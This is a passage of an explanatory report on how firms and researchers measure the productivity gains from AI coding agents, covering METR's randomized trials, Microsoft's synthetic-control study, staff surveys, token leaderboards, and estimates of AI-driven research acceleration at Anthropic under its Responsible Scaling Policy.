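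A second objection is that the developers had not learned to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. The trial found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer who had reported more than 50 hours worked roughly 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. A second developer then told the researchers that he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial, and he had been slower with AI. Including him brings the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero, but two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

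The study's setting also limits how far the result generalizes. Becker and colleagues say their findings are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Developers who relied heavily on AI may also have been underrepresented, because they had a reason to avoid a study that would take it away for half of their tasks.

The tools have changed most of all. In early 2025, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a task from these projects, but it typically left out tests and documentation. METR's review of public models in November 2026 is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code exceptionally well, so a firm should not use it to judge a current agent.

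### The second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. They completed more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. As before, METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use.

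For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The earlier 19% slowdown and the returning developers' 18% speedup do not establish that AI's effect on the same people reversed within a year, because six of the original 16 did not come back, and those who did were working under different conditions and choosing different tasks.

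METR concluded that these figures were probably a poor measure of AI's effect on the developers. Most of the measurement problems arose because the developers had come to rely on AI.

#### Refusals and lower pay

More developers than before declined to take part, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One participant compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If the developers who decline are the ones who gain most from AI, the trial leaves them out and its estimate of the time saved is too low.

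METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. This probably made refusals more common, since developers were now paid a third as much to give up AI. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some developers who would have joined for $150 may have declined for $50, even if their opinion of AI had not changed.

#### Withheld tasks

Developers who joined could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

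If developers withhold even a few tasks where AI would save the most time, a trial can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all eleven tasks, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 20, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the large task, the measured saving is 10%, from 20 hours to 18. Randomizing the ten remaining tasks doesn't correct this, because the developer withheld the large task before randomization.

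#### Unfinished tasks

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Long, tedious tasks are the most likely to be abandoned. If these tasks drop out of the group without AI but stay in the group with AI, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less helpful than it is. AI would look more helpful than it is if developers mainly abandoned short tasks they considered trivial, but that seems less likely.

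#### Changes in the work itself

Developers also told METR that once they had agents, they chose more of the tasks that agents do well. A trial that excludes those tasks again misses some of the benefit, but if they are included, the time saved may exaggerate the value of having an agent, because developers might never have done them by hand. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR therefore separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, which can differ widely.

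Some developers also said that their finished work differed with AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote or how good the code was. The trial compared only how long the work took, so its results could be biased in either direction. They would understate AI's benefit if it led developers to spend extra time adding useful tests, and overstate it if the time saved came with worse code.

#### Time with several agents

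A developer who starts an agent on one task often works on something else while it runs. Suppose Ruth spends three hours supervising three agents on separate tasks. If she logs three hours for each task, her total is nine hours, and the agents look three times as slow as they were. If she logs only the minutes she spent typing instructions, she leaves out the time she spent checking results and remembering where each task stood, and the agents look faster than they were.

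A developer who spends three hours on several tasks at once could divide the time equally among them, but that would be a convention, like splitting credit equally for a jointly produced feature. Totaling her work and hours for the whole day would avoid the division. A trial that randomizes each task separately cannot use daily totals, because the same day can include tasks from both groups.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

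METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. The two problems it judged most serious, refusals and withheld tasks, both lower the estimated saving. It says these problems seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

This judgment is about bias and does not remove the uncertainty due to chance. The data alone are still compatible with AI making the developers up to 9% slower. METR also relies on conversations with participants when it says AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

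The argument also depends on developers knowing where AI helps them. They refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to save them a lot of time, but the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, leaving those tasks out would shrink the sample without biasing it.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second trial's data and estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where developers had forecast a substantial benefit from AI. This suggests some connection between developers' forecasts and their actual gains, which supports the view that the trial missed some of the benefit. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%, far short of the tenfold savings that some developers described. But developers held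 back the tasks that promised tenfold savings, so the data cannot show whether those savings were real.

### Designs that might work better

One alternative is to randomly assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This reduces the incentive to withhold particular tasks and makes it possible to measure whole days of work. But people who won't give up AI for half of their work are even less likely to give it up completely. The estimate is also less precise, because 57 developers provide only 57 random assignments, compared with more than 800 in METR's study, and differences in skill between developers can easily obscure the effect of AI.

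Randomly assigning whole teams would also capture the agent's effects on colleagues, but it leaves fewer separate assignments to compare. The Microsoft trial assigned 1,130 developers in teams of about six, which gave only about 180 separate assignments. An employer can require a team to work without AI more easily than a researcher can persuade a volunteer to do so, but employers face pressure too. Cui and colleagues report that Microsoft's trial ended early, in 2023, because developers in the comparison group wanted access to Copilot.

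The more useful agents are, the more output a firm loses by running such a trial. If Ruth's team produces ten features a month with an agent and four without, the firm loses 36 features by putting the team in the comparison group for six months. If the agent adds almost nothing, the firm loses little output but needs many more teams to detect such a small effect.

METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. People who would refuse to work without AI for months may agree to do so for a day or a week, and researchers can check more closely that they follow the rules. However, a short trial misses faults that appear later, like the one in Ruth's reminders.

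Giving everyone the same fixed task, as in the 2022 trial, stops developers from choosing what to submit. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes also dropping the group that works without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each of 50 tasks would take a person without AI, then pay engineers to do them with the latest tools. The post estimates a cost of around $10,000 for each new model. One example task is a basic interpreter, a program that runs other programs, which the post estimates would take 80 hours by hand. This would save those 80 hours of work, but the measured uplift would only be as accurate as the estimate. If the task would actually take 40 hours, the study would report twice the true uplift in speed.

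METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a randomized trial from late 2026 in which every participant had AI. Participants had eight hours each to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. Each was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

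The pilot avoids several of the problems that spoiled the earlier trial. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't hold back tasks, and the eight hours counted only the time a person was actively working, however long the model ran. But it is still a pilot with a single task, scored by the script's running time, and most tickets have no score that clear. It also compares only two models, finding that people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Fable 5's speedup over working without AI would be 3.6 times if Opus 4.6 already doubled people's speed on this task, but only 1.8 times if Opus 4.6 made no difference. Measuring that speedup would require a group working without AI.

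## What company records and staff surveys can show

Few firms keep a group of engineers working without AI for comparison, so most judge their agents from records they already keep. The repository holds every commit and pull request, and the agent's logs show who used it and on which days. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, so the supplier's bill shows how many tokens the firm used. Managers can also ask their staff how much the tools help.

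None of this evidence shows what output would have been without the agent. Suppose the engineers at Ruth's firm who start using an agent in January go from merging 2.0 pull requests a week to 3.0, a rise of 50%. (Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer is also a before-and-after comparison.) Over the same period, colleagues who never used the agent go from 2.0 to 2.4 because a big release is due. If the agent's users would also have reached 2.4 without it, the agent raised their output from 2.4 to 3.0, or by 25%. That estimate is wrong if the two groups' output would have diverged anyway.

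### How Microsoft estimated the missing output

Murphy-Hill and colleagues made a more elaborate comparison of this kind at Microsoft in early 2026, as its engineers adopted two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. A developer types instructions to such an agent in a text window, and the agent runs commands on the developer's behalf. Their method, called a synthetic control, uses the output of people who did not adopt the agents to estimate what the adopters would have produced without them.

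The researchers selected engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5 to 11. For comparison, they sampled engineers who created pull requests but never used either agent, divided them at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per engineer per day. Everyone in both sets had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week window before the rollout.

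They then fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before January 5 to find the mix of the ten groups that best tracked the adopters' daily output. They applied the model to the ten groups' activity over the next 115 days to project what the adopters would have merged without the agents. The estimated effect is the difference between the adopters' actual output and that projection.

Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than projected. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies between 14.5% and 33.7% (the 95% credible interval). The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. Chance could explain the difference, so the study found no clear sign that the gain shrank as the novelty wore off.

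Copilot had already been available in Microsoft engineers' code editors for several years, so the 24% is an estimate of what command-line agents add to older AI tools. The gain over working with no AI could be larger.

### A pretend rollout in October

The adopters chose to use the tool, so there may be a selection effect. In a separate analysis of who took up Copilot CLI, engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. Colleagues' use mattered more, with odds 216% higher where over a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager already used the tool than where none did.

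A synthetic control can account for adopters who are always busier than other people, because the model is fitted to the adopters' past output. It fails if something else changed for them when they adopted agents. If several teams took up agents because they were starting a big project in January, the extra work on that project would look like an effect of the agents.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested the method by rerunning it with a false rollout date of October 6, 2025. A sound method should find almost no effect from a rollout that did not happen, and the estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. If the adopters had already been pulling far ahead of their colleagues in the autumn, this placebo test would probably have shown it. But the interval is also consistent with a drift of several percent, and a test set in October cannot detect a change that began in January.

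### Weeks with and without the agent

The study's second approach compares each engineer only with themselves:

*log(expected pull requests) = engineer effect + week effect + effect of days of agent use*

The engineer effect accounts for lasting traits such as skill and role, and the week effect accounts for holidays and deadlines that affect everyone. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days.

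Murphy-Hill and colleagues call these figures an association, not proof that heavier use raises output, because the weeks of heavy use may have contained easier tasks. The amount of coding also varies from week to week. Suppose Ruth spends one week writing code, opens the agent every day and merges five pull requests. She spends the next week in planning meetings, never opens the agent and merges one pull request. The records would show a large "effect" even if the agent had saved her no time.

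The same method ranked Copilot CLI above Claude Code, although public comparisons generally favored Claude Code for autonomous work. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more in the weeks they used it, compared with 11.4% for those who used only Claude Code. The researchers suggest that engineers used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and that this may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. Another firm would be unwise to choose between the tools based on this evidence.

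The researchers also say that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. The count rewards small, frequent changes and can miss costs such as added complexity. Ruth's reminders and a corrected spelling mistake would each count as one pull request. The outage four weeks later would not lower the count, and the repair would add another pull request to it.

### Speed and value in staff surveys

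Researchers can survey workers about value directly. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. It asked about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked about value, including how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

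The median answer for speed was 3 times. For value it was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

Both answers can be right, because people with agents take on different work. Suppose Ruth used to spend a 40-hour week on core features. With an agent, she finishes the same features in 30 hours and spends the other ten building dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so her speed has tripled. But if the team values the dashboards only as much as ten hours of her old work, the value of her weekly output has risen by a quarter, from 40 hours of her old work to 50.

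Estimates from code records have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the time that contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository spent on their code with an estimate of the time it would have taken without AI. It warns that the difference overstates the real gain, since some of that code would have been too much work to reproduce by hand. Epoch AI also estimated the hours actually worked from commit dates and had no true figures to check them against.

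There are good reasons to distrust the size of the gains reported in METR's survey. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and many of the other participants came from its staff's networks. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly the same answer but did not, which suggests that people find such counterfactuals hard to judge. METR's own employees, who knew how badly developers in its first trial had misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

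Optimism would probably inflate a person's answers about both speed and value, so the difference between the two answers may be more reliable than either one. METR suggests that companies also survey managers or productivity researchers, because they are closer to decisions about what AI spending is worth.

### Tasks that agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, uses several kinds of records to track how agents are changing the company's research. One measure is the share of tasks that agents complete without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated this share at 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

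The rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed. The effect could be large because success varies widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers delegated equal numbers of the two, the overall rate would be 52%. Raising the share of monitoring tasks to three quarters would increase it to about 66%, even if the agents had not improved.

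Even without this problem, the rate would not measure how much the agents contribute. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and the agents complete 46 of them. Those 46 tasks would have taken a person 138 hours, but someone has to check all 100 to find out which succeeded. If checking takes half an hour per task, or 50 hours in total, the net saving is 88 hours out of 300, or 29%. The saving is smaller still if the researchers would not have done some of the tasks without agents.

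The success rate can also understate what agents add, because it counts a key insight the same as any other finished task. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

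OpenAI also reported how heavily researchers use agents. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September, though a move to more expensive models could account for part of the increase. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as long as before. As The Rundown AI points out, running time is a poor guide to the quality of the output, and some researchers complained of "AI slop". Researchers evidently still value the agents, since the median respondent to a hypothetical question said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them.

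### Why the findings do not add up

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on coding assistants and judged it infeasible to average the results into one number. They found 187 different markers of productivity or closely related outcomes, and a typical study used about five.

Markers that sound alike often differ. Some studies timed tasks directly and reported the results in seconds, hours or percentage changes. Others asked developers whether they felt faster, using various scales. The time until a colleague approves a pull request also differs from the time until someone merges it. Wittig and colleagues conclude that even results about time are usually comparable only in direction, so a reader can tell that two studies both found a speedup but not which found the larger one.

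Among the results that the review classified by direction, 71% of those based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Part of this difference may come from the wording of surveys. Disagreement with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean that productivity stayed the same or that it fell, and the response doesn't distinguish between the two. The comparison is exploratory, because some papers supplied several results each and the two kinds of study differed in other ways.

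Few studies reported much about the conditions behind their results. The review counted 44 possible influences that researchers had discussed, such as a developer's experience or the complexity of the task, and 21 of them appeared in a single paper, METR's trial of early-2025 tools. Without knowing these conditions, nobody can tell whether Microsoft's 24% and another firm's 5% conflict or just come from different engineers doing different work.

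### When staff compete on a measure

So far the people producing the records have had little reason to distort them. That changes when a firm rewards a measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between one task that the employer can measure and another that it cannot:

*payoff = salary + bonus rate × measured effort − cost of total effort*

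Both tasks are equally tiring, but only one earns a bonus, so any bonus leads the worker to abandon the unmeasured task completely. With no bonus, the worker has no reason to favor either task and is willing to split the effort as the employer asks. (This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work for a salary alone.) If the employer needs both tasks done, a flat salary is better than a bonus, however accurately the employer can measure the first task.

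A bonus for merged pull requests would encourage Daniel to spend less time reading Ruth's code carefully. He probably wouldn't stop entirely, since he may take pride in careful review or fear an outage. As a partial remedy, Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. A firm could then reward some people for finished features and pay others a salary to review them.

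In 2026, staff at some companies competed over how many tokens they used, which does not measure output. According to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), a Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use. The dashboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Fortune (2026) reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals, and that the top user averaged 281 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

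Amazon staff reportedly used the company's internal AI tool for trivial tasks to move up a similar ranking. The company had said that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees told the *Financial Times* they thought managers were tracking it anyway. A ranking can distort behavior even when no money depends on it. Dave Treadwell, an Amazon executive, reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

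Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, later reported that the companies had scrapped the tracking after employees gave agents useless tasks. Meta says the employee chose to remove the dashboard and that the company had not asked for this.

Managers had some reason to encourage use. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that people rarely change how they work without a push. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. But token counts cannot test Bosworth's claim once people are competing on them, because an engineer who solves hard problems with an agent may use as many tokens as one who leaves it running overnight for no purpose. Engineers can also inflate their pull request counts, so Microsoft's estimate would mean much less if the company had ranked its engineers by how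 many they merged.

### From individual gains to company results

A firm can misjudge its gain even with accurate records of individual output, because code must be reviewed, tested and approved for release before customers can use it.

Suppose the engineers on Ruth's team write 20 pull requests a week and have 15 hours to review them. With agents they write 40. Each review now takes 36 minutes, because the code is less familiar, so the team can review 25 a week. Every engineer's output has doubled, but the team's has risen by only 25%, and the queue grows by 15 pull requests each week. A faster agent would lengthen the queue without raising the team's output, while nine more hours of reviewing a week would stop the queue from growing.

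*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

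| What the developer produces | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step toward a release, a packaged version of the software that people can install. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. Any value below 1 makes them complements, so more code is a poor substitute for someone's time to check and assemble it. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

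*[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3*

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. When θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%. Beyond that, more code has no noticeable further effect.

These developers chose when to adopt, and someone might take up an agent just as a burst of work begins. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by matching developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity and by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Their estimates are still much larger than Microsoft's. In their data, agents that work alongside a developer raised pull requests by 65%, compared with 24% at Microsoft. The gap may exist partly because Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools, and because public projects may need fewer approvals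 than a company's code.

More releases may not mean more use, either. The same researchers examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found an overall increase in new apps since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that firms build for internal use or sell to other businesses, such as Ruth's booking system.

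Evidence from whole firms is scarcer. Chen and Stratton found that pull requests rose 23% across firms, almost the same as Microsoft's figure, but they found no clear rise in finished work. A real gain may have been too small for the study to detect. A queue at review or testing would also produce this result, as would engineers spending the time they save on less important work, like Ruth's dashboards. Extra reviewers would help with a queue, but in the second case they would only speed up the delivery of unimportant features. Demirer and colleagues favor the bottleneck explanation, and MIT Sloan summarizes their conclusion as judging any tool by whether it eases constraints later in the process.

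A firm can also clear the queue by reading less. If Ruth's colleagues cut each review from 36 minutes to 20, their 15 hours would cover 45 pull requests, enough for all 40 that the team writes. The count of merged pull requests would then show that the team's output had doubled, just as it would if the reviewers had become that much better at their jobs.

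## How much of Anthropic's faster research is due to AI

A firm that overestimates its agents' contribution may cut the wrong jobs or pay for tools it doesn't need. At Anthropic, estimates of how much AI speeds up research also affect a safety commitment. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The concern is that models that help build better models could improve faster than anyone can test them.

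### The two conditions

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible to attribute the speedup to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in compute (the computing power used to train and run models) or other inputs.

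Anthropic can check the first condition by comparing its models' scores over time. The second depends on how fast the company would have progressed without AI's help. If Anthropic doubled its pace only by buying far more chips, it would not meet the threshold.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, which suggests that research has sped up. Kwa tried to work out how much more research the extra code implies.

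His measure is researcher uplift, the factor by which AI in effect speeds up everything a researcher does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that at an uplift of four, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings, without tiring.

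Kwa's simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies the inputs together:

*research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)*

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Other work includes thinking, writing and running experiments. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and leaves other work unchanged, then

*researcher uplift = M^β*

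Kwa sets β, coding's share of the work, at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The eightfold increase in code then gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. At this β, code has to quadruple for research output to double, because the extra code comes without extra thinking or experiments. The uplift depends heavily on β, and would be 1.9 if coding were 30% of the work and 4.3 if it were 70%.

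### How easily code replaces other work

Cobb-Douglas also fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1, so Kwa tried other values, using the same family of production functions that Demirer and colleagues used for software releases. For each value, he calculated how much AI must have sped up coding to produce eight times the code, assuming that researchers divide their time to best advance their research.

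| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. When code is a poor substitute, extra code soon loses its value, and researchers move their time elsewhere. AI must then have made coding enormously faster for them to write eight times as much code in less time, and this left them many more hours for everything else. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly the whole day on it. The extra hours of coding explain part of the increase, so AI must have sped up each hour by less. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code has grown by a factor of about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8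 happens to be close to that.

Kwa thinks it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, so he rules out elasticities well below 0.5. In his model, the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production would mean that AI had made coding about 270 times as fast and that researchers spent only 1.5% of their time on it. The two elasticities describe different inputs, so they can both be right. But if code is nearly as poor a substitute in research, a simpler explanation for the eightfold increase is that much of the new code adds little.

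### Wordy code and code of little value

AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.83 times as long with it (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is also 1.83 times as long as it used to be for the same function, the eightfold increase shrinks to a factor of 4.4, whose square root is about 2.1.

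Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. Unless the newer models write far wordier code than the ones just before them, most of the later growth has another cause.

AI may also help most with the code that matters least. Kwa modeled this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes low-stakes code 27 times as fast to write, it makes high-stakes code three times as fast. This lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.84 and 2.08 if the code is also 1.83 times as wordy. Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done by hand. At METR, Kwa has seen people redo a project's entire statistical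 method for one sanity check. Redwood Research had similarly guessed that engineers whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes very low-value code easy to write.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. Nate Rush found an uplift of two plausible but thought Kwa had relied too heavily on a single metric, since several modest problems could add up. For example, if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has almost no value, useful code has grown by a factor of about 2.7, and the uplift is only 1.6. Rush also questioned which people the average should cover. Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, including engineers who build products for customers and may do nothing to speed up research.

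The estimate could also be too low, because the model includes only AI's help with code. If AI also multiplied other work by 1.3, Kwa's figure of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so making them 2.8 times as fast does not make AI progress 2.8 times as fast. Kwa uses a production function that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested:

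*speed of research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45*

Applying it with compute held constant gives these results:

| Assumption about the eightfold increase in code | Researcher uplift | Speedup in research progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| All of it counts | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| The code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| The code is 1.5 times as wordy and half has little value | 1.63 | 1.31 |

When Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it said it remained far from a lasting "AI-attributable doubling" of its rate of progress. Kwa's estimate is compatible with that statement, because AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of progress.

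Cotra, who also works at METR, thinks a doubling takes a much larger uplift. A model's capabilities depend on the compute used to train it and the quality of the methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that labor and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, so if experiment compute is fixed, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs still more labor to keep up its new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months of acceleration, the required uplift is ten.

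The figures of 3.5 and ten differ largely because they are based on different kinds of progress. Greenblatt's formula covers research, whereas Cotra asks what it would take to double the growth of the models' overall capabilities, which is what the policy's first condition concerns. Under Cotra's assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 would leave Anthropic far from the threshold.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Participants in METR's own trial had misjudged how much AI changed their speed.

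### METR's assessment

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR measured how fast the models improved and then investigated why. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the assessment was done. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

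METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither requested nor received access to the models. The scores came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. From October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

The 95% interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of benchmark task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which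 would make the later rise look larger.

Drawing on other evidence as well, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They said they would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

A near-doubling in the pace of progress does not by itself show that AI did the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the industry's best score on its index had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The next jump could likewise have come from people discovering a better training method.

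METR nevertheless guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

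METR's reasons for the 80% are mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Publishing all of it might not end the argument, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

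Even if AI's share of the speedup were firmly established at 80%, people could still dispute whether the threshold had been met. If the pace of research doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. That is too little if AI must account for a full doubling, as the phrase "AI-attributable doubling" suggests. But it would meet the threshold if the pace must double and AI must plausibly be the main reason, which is closer to Cotra's summary of the policy.

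### Compute for experiments

A company uses training compute to produce a model and research compute to test ideas for the next one. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research compute probably did grow faster. If AI lets researchers devise and write twice as many experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to provide twice as much compute to run them.

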